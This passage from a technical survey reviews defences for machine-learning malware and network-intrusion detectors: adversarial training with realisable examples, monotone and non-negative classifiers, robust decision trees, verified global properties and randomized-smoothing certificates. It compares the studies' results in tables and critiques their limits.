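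The unrealistic attacks were PGD and JSMA. JSMA is a gradient attack whose examples the model misclassifies with less confidence. The realistic attacks were PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. PK-Greedy, the code-copying attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, requires full knowledge of the model, while EvadeDroid uses only the model's decisions.

Running either realistic attack takes over 200 seconds per app. Bostani and colleagues therefore worked out in advance how each available code change alters the features, and trained on vectors that combine these alterations. Each vector is realisable, meaning an attacker could build a working app to match it, but nobody has to build the app for training. This reduced the time to about one second per example, which is still slow, as training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take around 15 hours per epoch.

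Training on realisable examples did not always protect better than training on unrealistic ones. On DREBIN features, training a neural network with PK-Greedy, a realisable attack, gave it a robustness gain of 63.6% against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training with JSMA, an unrealistic attack, gave gains of 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

On the dense RAMDA features, realisable examples did better. Neural networks and decision trees trained with EvadeDroid resisted both attacks. The same training gave the linear model a 31.7% gain against PK-Greedy, compared with 0.5% on DREBIN. Bostani and colleagues suggest that training can cover more of the vulnerable region when the feature space has fewer dimensions.

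The clearest advantage of realisable examples is that they reduce ordinary detection performance only slightly. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, on unaltered apps from the smaller collection. The attacks PGD, JSMA and PK-Greedy generated the training examples.

| Model and features | No hardening | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
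| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Linear, DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Linear, RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

On RAMDA, the linear model lost almost 20 points when trained on PGD examples and less than one when trained on PK-Greedy examples. The neural network lost little with any attack. A linear model has a single flat boundary, so moving it to catch an impossible example also moves it near genuine apps that are far from that example. A neural network can bend its boundary around the new examples and leave the rest roughly in place.

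The experiments also suggest that adversarial training doesn't need the most damaging examples the defender can find. Of 240 models trained with JSMA, 120 were more robust than their counterparts trained with PGD, so neither attack was consistently better for training. Nor is an attacker with full knowledge always the worst case. In most of the tests on neural networks hardened with PGD, EvadeDroid did more damage than PK-Greedy, even though it uses much less knowledge of the target, because it can make different changes to an app.

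Some of the differences between individual models may be noise. For the decision tree on RAMDA, robust accuracy against PK-Greedy was 58.1% when training allowed 50 changed features, 18.8% when it allowed 55 and 49.2% when it allowed 60. Nothing about the threat changes that abruptly over this range. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seeds instead of repeating each run, so the experiment is reproducible but does not show how much the results vary between seeds.

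### What the examples must share with the attack

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on more unrealistic examples brought no benefit for Windows malware, while Bostani and colleagues found that a larger share of unrealistic examples in training often made neural networks more robust on Android. The two studies used different platforms, features and attacks, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about how many examples to use.

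The two studies agree much more closely on why adversarial training succeeds. Bostani and colleagues counted how often training and the later attack altered each feature. When training protected a neural network well, both had altered many of the same features. This overlap is a form of the similarity in direction that Dyrmishi and colleagues found in the botnet data. Both studies therefore suggest that a training example helps if it resembles what the attacker will do, so even a realisable example may not help if the attacker makes different changes.

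The byte-level results fit this explanation. They also show that running as a program is neither enough to make an example useful nor necessary:

| Training examples for MalConv | Do the files run? | Chosen to mislead the network? | Disp succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| Random displacements | Yes | No | 78% |
| Chosen displacements, up to five passes | Yes | Yes | 13% |
| Greedy, individual bytes | No | Yes | 67% |
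| GreedyBlock, contiguous blocks | No | Yes | 10% |

The last two rows do not isolate the effect of the blocks, because GreedyBlock also added dropout, trained for longer and had 375 attempts. Dropout alone cannot explain the difference between the rows, since the networks trained with dropout but without altered files had low robustness.

Easily generated examples are therefore worth trying for a defender, provided that the final test uses attacks that produce working programs. Bostani and colleagues give more specific advice, recommending realisable examples for deep networks on dense features and warning against unrealisable ones for linear models on any features.

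### Letting the attacker and the detector adapt in turn

A neural network can learn from new attacks after every batch, but a random forest can't adjust in such small steps. The defender therefore usually attacks the finished forest, adds the successful examples to the training data and trains again. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this adversarial retraining. But the examples were made against the old forest, and the attacker can adapt to the new one.

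Jurečková and colleagues repeat the cycle until the attacker finds nothing new. They describe it as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the defender's problem contains the solution to the attacker's. This is the min-max objective of adversarial training, except that the attacker and defender may have different loss functions.

The procedure alternates between attack and retraining. The attack tool MAB-Malware tries combinations of modifications on each malicious training program until one evades the detector, then removes the modifications it didn't need. The defender then trains a new random forest on the original data and the successful examples from every round so far. Without the older examples, the attacker could evade the new detector by returning to an earlier method.

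Jurečková and colleagues tested this on three malware families, using EMBER's features and 250 malicious and 250 benign samples for each family. The table shows the share of malicious test programs that evaded each detector, with the average number of queries per successful evasion in brackets.

| Family | No hardening | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% (16) | 6.3% (932) | 0% |
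| Strab | 77.4% (31) | 45.3% (80) | 1.9% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96.0% (16) | 90.0% (60) | 0% |

One round of adversarial training was nearly enough for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. The number of new evasive programs the attacker found in each round helps explain the difference. For Mokes, it found 130, 139, 5 and 4 before the process ended. For DCRat, it found 155 in each of three rounds and then none, so a defender who judged the method after two rounds would have concluded that it did not work. Accuracy on unaltered programs did not fall for any family, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

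The test is too small to support the claim of "near-total immunity". The percentages imply only about 50 malicious test programs per family, and zero evasions among 50 are compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. The 1.9% for Strab is apparently one program out of 53, so the average of 3,118 queries would describe only that program. The number of benign test files is similar, so the experiment also can't show whether the hardened forests would meet a false positive limit of 0.1% or even 1%.

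Jurečková and colleagues interpret the end of the process as an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. But MAB-Malware both generated the training examples and carried out the final attack, and the researchers had chosen the three families because the tool evaded detection on them so often. The process ended when MAB-Malware ran out of successful modifications, and an attacker with other modifications, such as the code changes in Disp, might still succeed.

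## Can a model be built so that some attacks cannot work?

Adversarial training leaves a detector exposed to changes unlike those in its training examples. Another approach is to restrict the model so that a class of changes can never lower its score. This works when attackers can easily change a feature in one direction but not the other. For example, anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, but an attacker would struggle to get Microsoft to sign malware.

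### Scores that never fall

A classifier f is monotone if raising any feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the score. Suppose an attacker can only raise features. If the detector flags a program x at threshold τ, then for every altered version x':

$$\tau \le f(x) \le f(x')$$

The detector therefore flags x' as well. This proof holds no matter how many changes the attacker makes or how large they are, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

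For example, a detector might read four yes/no features: whether a program is packed, whether it opens at least 32 files, whether it lacks a trusted signature, and whether it imports a printing library. The attacker can turn any "no" into a "yes", but not the reverse. Suppose ordinary training gives these features weights of 2, 2, 1 and −3, where the last is negative because programs that print are mostly benign. The detector flags scores of 3 or more. A monotone version can't have negative weights, so its weight for printing is 0.

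| Program | Packed | Many files | No trusted signature | Prints | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Same malware, printing library added | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Same malware, packed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Same malware, both changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Benign document converter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The ordinary detector misses both versions with the printing library, while the monotone one catches all four. But the monotone detector also flags the document converter, which has the same features as the malware in the second row. Raising the threshold to 4 would remove this false alarm, but the detector would then miss the original malware. With any monotone detector, a benign program that has every feature of a malicious one must score at least as high.

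### What detectors lose without evidence of benignness

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, tried this on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. Of the 13 feature categories in an earlier detector, they kept eight, including imports, file operations and registry changes, because an attacker can easily add such items but may break the malware by removing them. They dropped the others, such as the network addresses a program contacts, because an attacker can change them at will.

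Incer and colleagues first had to recode some features. For example, the earlier detector had a separate feature for each packing tool, so switching tools would lower one and raise another. The team replaced these with a single feature for any packer. They also reversed the signature features, so that 1 means a program lacks a particular trusted signature.

Their monotone XGBoost model detected 61.9% of malware at a 1.0% false positive rate, averaged over five test periods. An ordinary XGBoost model using all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this roughly 13-point difference the cost of security, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dropping features from that of the monotone constraint. They also ran no attacks, so the robustness depends on their judgement of what attackers can do with little effort.

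Running a monotone model alongside an ordinary one, and flagging a file if either model flags it, recovers much of the lost detection. In one test, the monotone model caught 56% of malware and the ordinary one caught 69%, while the two together caught 73%, with 1.1% false positives. An attacker limited to the easy changes can't hide the 56% that the monotone model catches, but may be able to hide the other 17%.

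Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, and also runs them alongside ordinary classifiers. It says they detect less malware overall, but that on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that its other models miss. Microsoft also reports that some attackers obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, so the signature assumption can fail. Incer and colleagues reduce this risk by trusting only well-known signers with no malware in the training data, but a stolen signing key would still defeat the feature.

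Neural networks can be made monotone by keeping their weights non-negative. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) did this by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of benign files then have no effect on the score, but during training they still help set how much malicious evidence the model requires. The table compares ordinary and non-negative models, in percent. The n-gram model reads short byte strings, and the spam filters read words.

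| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Malicious inputs detected without an attack | Evasion by adding content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 → 89.4 | 97.2 → 88.8 | 95.4 → 0.6 |
| Byte n-grams | 95.5 → 91.1 | 98.7 → 88.5 | 100 → 0 |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | 96.5 → 82.6 | 99.3 → 82.0 | 100 → 0 |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 99.7 → 93.6 | 99.9 → 94.0 | 100 → 0 |

Adding 41 byte strings evaded the ordinary n-gram model every time, and adding only seven and four words evaded the two ordinary spam filters. But the accuracy figures don't show how much the constraint would reduce detection at a strict false positive rate. About 9% of the files that each version of MalConv flagged were benign.

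*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tried softer limits on the weights to recover the lost accuracy, but the proof no longer applies once an added feature can lower the score.

### When adding content lowers a feature

In theory, the non-negative MalConv should have had an evasion rate of zero. Fleshman and colleagues traced the remaining 0.6% to the special symbol that pads short files to MalConv's fixed input length. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malice. Appended bytes replace some of the padding and so remove some of that evidence, and random bytes worked as well as chosen ones.

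Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding symbol's embedding at zero. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which applies non-negative weights to a different kind of malware detector, cites other studies that evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending bytes, and attributes the problem to MalConv's embedding layer as a whole. Replacing one symbol with another can lower some of the embedding's values, and therefore the score, even if every weight is non-negative.

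Features that measure proportions have a similar problem. The 33,334-byte program from EMBER contains 3,818 zero bytes, or 11.5% of the file. If an attacker appends 33,334 nonzero bytes, the share falls to 5.7%, although every original byte is still there. A monotone model that treats a high share of zeros as suspicious would give the program a lower score. Using the raw count would fix this, but large benign files would look more suspicious because they contain more bytes. Averages in flow records have the same problem. Adding ten 60-byte packets to the ten-packet flow lowers its mean packet length from 400 bytes to 230.

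Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, compared monotone and ordinary classifiers using eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs. On EMBER's features, an ordinary neural network resisted every attack on 82.0% of the programs, while a monotone one did so on only 71.5%. Monotone boosted trees were also no more robust than ordinary ones.

They then selected 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. With these features, no attack evaded the monotone network, but its area under the ROC curve was only 69.0%. An ordinary network with the same features reached 89.9% and also resisted every attack. The monotone constraint therefore lowered the area under the curve by 20.9 percentage points without measurably improving robustness beyond what the better features achieved.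 It does provide a proof that some attacks cannot work, which the ordinary network lacks.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of suitably transformed features. The theorem doesn't give a defender a method for finding good features, because the transformed feature could simply be the detector's own verdict. If no attack can turn "malicious" into "benign", the verdict is already a feature that attackers can't lower.

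Their system, ERDALT, tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with one to the equivalent CreateFileEx, the first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns weighted sums that the known attacks don't lower and passes them to a monotone network. On EMBER's features, it resisted every attack on 96.0% of the programs, with an area under the ROC curve of 93.0%.

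Gimenez and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They deleted every feature that any of their example attacks had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. No attack evaded this forest, and its area under the ROC curve was 95.2%. Both methods relied on example attacks made with the same toolkit later used to test them, so an attacker using other transformations might still lower the remaining features.

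Execution logs fit the monotone assumption better because they only grow while a program runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to these logs, so new lines can only raise the estimated probability of malware, and harmless activity can't cancel out earlier suspicious activity.

### Restricting only the end of the network

Requiring non-negative weights throughout a network makes it much less able to separate the classes. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, avoid this with MalSets, an Android malware detector that requires non-negative weights only in the last layer. MalSets encodes each of an app's features separately as a list of 200 numbers, then keeps the largest value at each position. The last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these maxima.

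Adding features can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged:

$$r(S \cup o) = \max\left(r(S),\, r(o)\right) \ge r(S)$$

Here S is the app's original set of features, o is the set the attacker adds, and r gives the maxima. For example, with two positions instead of 200, an app with maxima of (5, 1) that gains a feature encoded as (2, 4) then has maxima of (5, 4). The encoder can be any network, because the proof relies only on the maximum and the last layer.

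MalSets can also read features that did not exist when it was trained, because it uses a general text encoder to turn each feature's name into a vector. Most Android detectors use a fixed list of features, but 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year. Reading more features particularly helps a monotone model, because a benign app is then less likely to have every feature of a malicious one. Herzog and colleagues report that 32% of malware has this overlap with a benign app when the detector uses a list of 10,000 features, but only 3% does when the detector reads every feature.

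They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating them each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacks copied up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious app. The table gives F1 scores without an attack and the percentage success rate of Pierazzi and colleagues' code-copying attack.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotone |
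|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Neural network, fixed list | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100 | 0 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5 | 0 |

The constraint still lowers MalSets's F1 score by a fifth, but MalSets starts from a better detector, so it ends up slightly ahead of the ordinary fixed-list network.

MalSets has a smaller advantage if the ordinary version can learn from the attacks. When the attacked apps entered the monthly updates, the ordinary version's F1 score was 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. The ordinary version's score fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept altering each app until it was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling, while MalSets' score stayed at 38.4.

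These attacks only add content. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model and describe removing malicious features from working apps as an open problem.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

Attackers can move many features up or down, but only by a limited amount. Monotonicity doesn't help with these features, but a defender can account for those limits when building decision trees. An ordinary tree chooses each test to separate the classes in the training data as well as possible, regardless of how close the records lie to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives an example of a split that classifies 80% of points correctly, but none if an attacker can move each point within a small box around its original position.

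The paper's method evaluates each split by its worst case. Records too far from the threshold for the attacker to move across it stay on their original side. The method assumes that the rest end up on whichever side makes the split perform worst.

Suppose four malicious flows have mean packet lengths of 300, 340, 400 and 410 bytes, with 90, 80, 60 and 55 packets. Four benign flows have means of 430, 600, 700 and 800 bytes, with 20, 30, 40 and 45 packets. The attacker can change a malicious flow's mean by up to 30 bytes and its packet count by up to 15. Actual methods use measures such as Gini impurity, which describes how mixed the classes are on each side of a split, but counting errors shows the idea:

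| Flows labelled malicious | Errors without an attack | Worst case, changes in both directions | Worst case, packets can only be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean below 420 bytes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean below 450 bytes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 50 packets | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the attacker changes neither feature, the first and third tests are equally good. If the attacker can raise or lower both features, the second test is best, because its one false alarm is better than two missed attacks. But if removing packets would break the attack, the third test makes no errors.

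A single symmetric distance cannot represent this difference, so *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses boxes whose size depends on the feature and the direction of change. The easier a change is for the attacker, the further the box extends in that direction.

Other methods make the worst-case search more flexible or faster. *Treant* (2019) lets the defender describe the attacker with rules. It assigns each record that can cross the threshold to the side that causes the greater loss. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), this flexibility slows training because Treant runs a numerical solver for every split. GROOT, the method in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), calculates the worst-case Gini impurity directly. It also tries thresholds exactly as far from a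 training value as the attacker can move it, where the record with that value can no longer cross.

An ensemble built from robust splits may not itself be robust. Proving that no small change evades it takes an exact search or a verification method. The boxes also include rows that no traffic can produce, so training may reject a useful split.

### Properties that hold for every input

Robustness tests and most certificates apply to particular inputs, such as those in a test set. New malware may look different, and results on the test set may not carry over to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, train classifiers to satisfy rules for every possible input. They define five properties:

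| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it |
| Stability | Changing a chosen feature to any value changes the score by at most a fixed amount |
| High confidence | If the classifier is, for example, at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing its cheap features can't make the verdict benign |
| Redundancy | To reverse such a confident verdict through cheap features, an attacker must change at least one in every group of them |
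| Small neighbourhood | Small changes to any number of features change the score by at most a fixed amount |

The high-confidence property lets a defender keep features that are useful but easy to change. These features can still affect borderline cases, where deleting them would lose information. However, the property does not protect an input that the classifier rates at 97%. Stability doesn't rule out evasion either, because even a small drop in the score can take an input below the threshold.

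The classifier is a set of rules, each of which adds a value to the score when its conditions hold. An ensemble of decision trees is a special case with one rule per leaf. To check a property, the verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates it. It does this with an integer program similar to the one for finding the smallest evasion of a tree ensemble, but with two inputs. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs.

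Chen and colleagues illustrate the training with a detector of cryptojacking, in which a web page uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many web workers, which are background tasks in the browser, so the score should never fall as their number rises. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier finds a counterexample. A page that uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code, scores higher with one web worker than with three.
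2. The rules that apply to the first page add up to R₁, and those that apply to the second add up to R₂. The trainer adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, which also covers every other pair of pages that trigger the same rules.
3. The trainer replaces the rules with a smooth approximation, updates it by gradient descent under all the constraints so far, and converts it back to exact rules.
4. The verifier checks the new classifier, and the cycle repeats until it finds no counterexample.

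The algorithm then adds another tree to improve accuracy and repairs any violations the new tree introduces. It stops with a failure if the constraints contradict one another. The guarantee comes from the final check on the exact rules, so the approximation used in training doesn't weaken it.

A detector of spam accounts on Twitter satisfied all five properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than an ordinary XGBoost model's, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. These losses are modest, but the account detector uses only 15 features and the cryptojacking detector only seven. A current EMBER vector has 2,568 features, and these results don't show whether training and verification would remain practical at that size.

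The defender must also choose the right properties. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Twitter account should look less suspicious as it gains followers, because followers are expensive to buy. If followers became cheap, the model would still satisfy this verified property, but attackers could lower their scores by buying followers.

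## What can be guaranteed for network traffic?

Chen and colleagues verify rules that hold for every possible input, but they tested them only on classifiers with a few features. Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers, but its guarantee covers one input at a time. The method classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. The margin of the vote determines a certified radius, and no change an attacker makes within that radius can alter the prediction.

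### Noise and votes

In the image version, each copy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the original classifier f gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\left[f(x+\delta) = c\right], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability p above one half, the prediction stays the same for every change with an L_2 length of up to

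$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, R is about 0.58. If the features are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, an attacker could move one feature by 0.58 standard deviations, or several features by smaller amounts, without changing the result.

The formula comes from the worst case, so it holds for every classifier that gives the winning class probability p. Changing the input moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. Of these classifiers, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For that classifier, a move of length d lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 99% to 87%, and a move of 0.58 lowers it to 50%, where the prediction can change.

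In practice, the defender doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of copies. The calculation uses a lower bound on p, which is too high with a probability of at most α. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), so even a unanimous vote doesn't give an unlimited radius. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses 200 copies and sets α to 0.001. The table shows what this α allows when σ is 0.25:

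| Copies that agree | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 198 of 200 | 0.945 | 0.40 |
| 200 of 200 | 0.966 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |

If fewer than 123 of 200 copies get the same label, the bound doesn't exceed one half, and the smoothed classifier abstains. More noise raises the radius for a given vote but makes the copies harder to classify, so the vote becomes less decisive.

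### What goes wrong on flows

Wang, Wang and colleagues (*BARS*, 2023) object that an L_p guarantee gives every feature the same radius. This makes sense for pixels, which all measure the same thing, but a flow record mixes durations, counts and sizes with different distributions. Suppose a detector's output changes when the mean gap between packets moves by 0.2 standard deviations, but the detector tolerates a change of 3 standard deviations in mean packet length. A single radius can't exceed 0.2, so the guarantee leaves out most of the detector's tolerance for changes in length.

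Image noise also alters every feature, including those the attacker can't change. If noise in the victim's replies changes some of the detector's predictions, the vote becomes less decisive and the radius shrinks, even though no attacker could exploit that weakness.

Many of the noisy copies also describe traffic that could not exist. The ten-packet flow from earlier might become a flow of 9.7 packets whose mean length doesn't match its total. The guarantee still holds, because the certified ball includes every row within it that real traffic could produce. But many of the detector's votes are on rows it will never receive, so the certificate may understate how well it handles real ones.

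Inserted packets cause a more basic problem for detectors that read a sequence of packet sizes. If an attacker puts a 60-byte packet in front of packets of 60, 1,400, 60 and 1,400 bytes, the sequence grows from four entries to five. Gaussian noise never changes the number of entries, so the guarantee doesn't cover the insertion. Padding the shorter sequence with a zero at the end doesn't help much, because three of the original four positions still differ by 1,340 bytes each.

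### Shaping the noise to the detector

BARS addresses the problem of scale by giving features different amounts of noise. For independent Gaussian noise with a separate standard deviation σ_i for each feature, the guarantee covers every change δ that satisfies

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \le \left(\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)^2$$

When p is 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2, so noise of 0.1 on the mean gap and 1.5 on the packet length would certify a change of 0.2 in the gap or 3 in the length. These values match the detector in the example.

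BARS learns the noise from training data, so the defender doesn't have to set it. Its Distribution Transformer converts standard noise into noise with a different distribution for each feature. One gradient search adjusts the relative amounts of noise on different features, and another adjusts the overall scale. Both are meant to place the noisy copies close to the detector's decision boundary. All inputs share the resulting noise distributions, so the searches don't have to run again for each new flow.

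Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three systems with different designs. Kitsune learns to reconstruct benign traffic and flags flows it reconstructs badly. CADE looks for traffic from classes absent from its training data, and ACID sorts traffic into known classes. BARS gave larger certified regions than the baseline methods on all three. It also took 99% less time on average than complete certification, which computes exact guarantees for neural networks.

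BARS measures the size of these regions by averaging the largest certified change to each feature. In the example, the average of 0.2 and 3 is 1.6, but an attacker who changes the gap by 0.3 is already outside the region. A higher average may therefore come from features that were never very useful for evasion. The guarantee also doesn't cover changing every feature by its maximum at once, because the region is rounded and has no corners.

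### Using the slope as well as the vote

*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also shapes the noise, but gets more information from the noisy copies. The basic formula has to assume the worst classifier with a given winning probability. MARS also estimates the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which indicates how quickly that probability changes near the input. If it changes slowly, the worst case is impossible and the certified radius can grow. MARS then measures how sensitive the output is to each feature and gives each its own radius. It can use Gaussian, Laplacian or uniform noise, for L_2, L_1 and L-infinity guarantees respectively.

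Huang, Lin and colleagues tested CADE and ACID on three datasets drawn from CIC-IDS-2018, a public collection of attack and benign traffic. They used 100 noisy copies to predict the class and 10,000 to certify it. The average L_2 radius was larger than with BARS in all nine reported comparisons, but the gain was below 0.25% in five. Three others were between 1.75% and 7.49%, and the last, for attempts to guess SSH passwords, was 93.66%.

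The methods differ more in the share of inputs they certify at a given radius. For CADE, MARS kept 100% certified accuracy up to a radius of about 0.4, while the certified accuracy of the earlier methods dropped sharply just above 0.15. The password attacks may explain much of this gap, since the methods had almost equal average radii on CADE's other classes.

MARS also raised ACID's robust accuracy on botnet traffic under actual attacks. Compared with the undefended detector, the gain was 33.94% under L-infinity PGD and 10.01% under EAD, an L_1 attack. MARS beat BARS by 10.11% under EAD, so BARS did slightly worse there than no defence. A larger certified region doesn't guarantee better results against attacks that go beyond it.

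The separate radii help identify which features a classifier is sensitive to. ACID was most sensitive to features based on the time between packets and least sensitive to forward packet lengths. Its sensitivity to timing is a weakness because attackers can easily delay packets, and simulated network delays reduced its accuracy considerably. A defender could respond by removing some timing features or training on delayed traffic. But BARS and MARS smooth a fixed list of features, and Huang, Lin and colleagues leave certificates for structural changes, such as adding or deleting parts of an input, to future work.

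### Padding, delays and inserted packets

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the noise to the traffic instead of the feature table. It considers attackers who lengthen packets, delay them and insert dummy packets, possibly all in the same flow. Lengthening and delaying add to existing values, while inserting packets changes the sequence itself. CertTA accounts for all three changes when it generates the noisy copies, and derives a certified region for attacks that combine them.

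This also solves the problem of inconsistent features. If the noise lengthens a packet before the detector computes its statistics, the total, mean and rate all change together. The certificate then covers the side effects of the attacker's change, and the defender doesn't need a formula for each one. Because smoothing uses only the detector's outputs, the same approach works for models that read flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes.

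Yan and colleagues tested six such models: kFP, supervised versions of Kitsune and Whisper, DFNet, YaTC and TrafficFormer. They used two traffic datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23, and three attacks, including Amoeba, the reinforcement-learning attack that Jin and Apostolaki compared with PANTS. They report that their method gives much stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing, BARS and RS-Del (which randomly deletes parts of a sequence), with very little loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic. The gap with BARS is partly due to scope, because BARS was not designed to cover inserted packets.

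Yan and colleagues ran the experiments on a server with three graphics cards and estimate that repeating all of them could take several weeks. Even with saved models and attacks, a demonstration with one dataset and one model needs about six hours of computation for the main robustness results. These times cover much more than certifying a single flow, so they don't show whether CertTA could keep up with live traffic.

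A certificate covers only limited changes, so Yan and colleagues also combine CertTA with anomaly detectors, which should catch larger changes because they make the flow look unusual. They report that this defends well against attacks of varying strength. But the combination has no guarantee of its own, because a change could be too large for the certificate to cover and still look too ordinary for the anomaly detector to flag.

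### Noise only where the attacker can act

Li keeps Gaussian noise but adds it only to features that a remote attacker can set directly. The detectors are two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which Li fine-tuned to classify flow records written as text.

On CIC-IDS-2018, 14 of the 25 features receive noise, including the destination port, protocol, TCP flags, initial window size, and the number of packets and bytes the attacker sends. Noise is added to 25 of 82 features on HIKARI-2021, which contains encrypted traffic, and 27 of 83 on RT-IoT2022, which contains traffic from connected devices. On both, these features include the gaps between the attacker's own packets.

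Zaro divides the features quite differently, fixing the TCP flags but letting the attacker change flow-wide rates. Li classes these rates as only indirectly controllable and adds no noise to them. Li's guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks that change these rates, because it holds only if every noise-free feature stays exactly the same.

Li argues that dependencies between features only make the certificate more cautious. This is true when all the dependent features receive noise, but not when the attacker's change also affects a feature without noise. For example, padding the ten-packet flow raises its rate, so a detector that reads the rate without added noise has no guarantee for the padded flow, however small the padding.

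One of Li's experiments suggests adding a little noise to the remaining features as a remedy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the main features, changed certified accuracy by at most two points. By the formula for unequal noise, the guarantee would then also cover side effects on the remaining features up to a fifth as large as the changes to the main features, though Li didn't calculate this wider guarantee.

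### How many flows receive a certificate?

Certified accuracy is the share of test flows that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Abstentions count as failures. The table gives Li's results in percent, with σ at 0.25. The middle column uses the radius that covers an attacker who can move every noisy feature by 0.05 at once. For 14 features, that radius is 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. The last column comes from models that Li trained and certified with noise on all features.

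| Dataset and model | Controllable features, radius 0.05 | Controllable features, 0.05 on each | All features, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 76 | 69 | 57 |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 82 | 65 | 99 |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 4 | 3 | 67 |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10 | 4 | 60 |

The models first had to learn to classify noisy flows, so Li added two noisy copies of each training flow with the same label. Without these copies, certified accuracy on the first two datasets was between 14% and 57%. Two copies weren't enough for RT-IoT2022, but four raised certified accuracy there to 76% for LLaMA3 and 69% for Qwen3. However, using four copies instead of two lowered LLaMA3's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%.

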